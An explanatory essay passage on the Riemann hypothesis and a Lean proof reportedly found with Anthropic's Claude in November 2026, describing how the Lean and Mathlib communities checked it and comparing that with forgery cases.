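The points where the zeta function equals zero are closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. They include the negative even numbers (−2, −4, −6 and so on). The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is that all the others have a real part of exactly ½. A formal statement of the hypothesis has to exclude the negative even numbers, because otherwise it would be false.

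On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read in a day. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it as correct using the four questions that Xena had recommended.

| What might have been wrong | How the communities checked |
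|---|---|
| The formal statement might not express the Riemann hypothesis | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement, which was already in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library |
| The code might not compile | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof |
| The code might prove a different statement | Two independent tools compared its theorem with Mathlib's |
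| The proof might exploit a flaw in the checker | Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it |

The first check was stronger because Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described the statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* over a year before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit Alpöge's argument. In the Salamander Letter case, by contrast, the forger had supplied the standard himself.

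The standard could still have changed unnoticed if the new code had altered Mathlib's definition of the zeta function or assumed the conclusion as an extra axiom. Sutherland (2026) ruled out both in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, and the proof depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.

The last check mattered because Lean had recently had a bug of the kind that can let a false proof through. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is sound. The communities also ran the checkers on an exported copy of the proof that couldn't execute code, so malicious instructions in the original files couldn't interfere. The checkers were separate programs that all used the same statement, which experts had vetted in advance,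 whereas one bad sample can mislead several handwriting experts.

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician writing in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), believes results that Lean has verified but calls this basically an appeal to authority. He doesn't think he knows a result until he has studied the proof and convinced himself. Most readers, including most mathematicians, are in this position, but they have to take much less on trust than the museum that bought *Emmaus*. They rely on a short public statement, its definitions and a few programs, and anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the checks.

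Understanding the proof is taking longer. Rubinstein (2026) ran his own checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, found no error, and published an explanation of why the formal theorems match what mathematicians mean by them. He also began a version for human readers with the help of three AI systems. By 22 November the draft had 265 pages and still relied on thirteen numbered hypotheses that it didn't prove outright.
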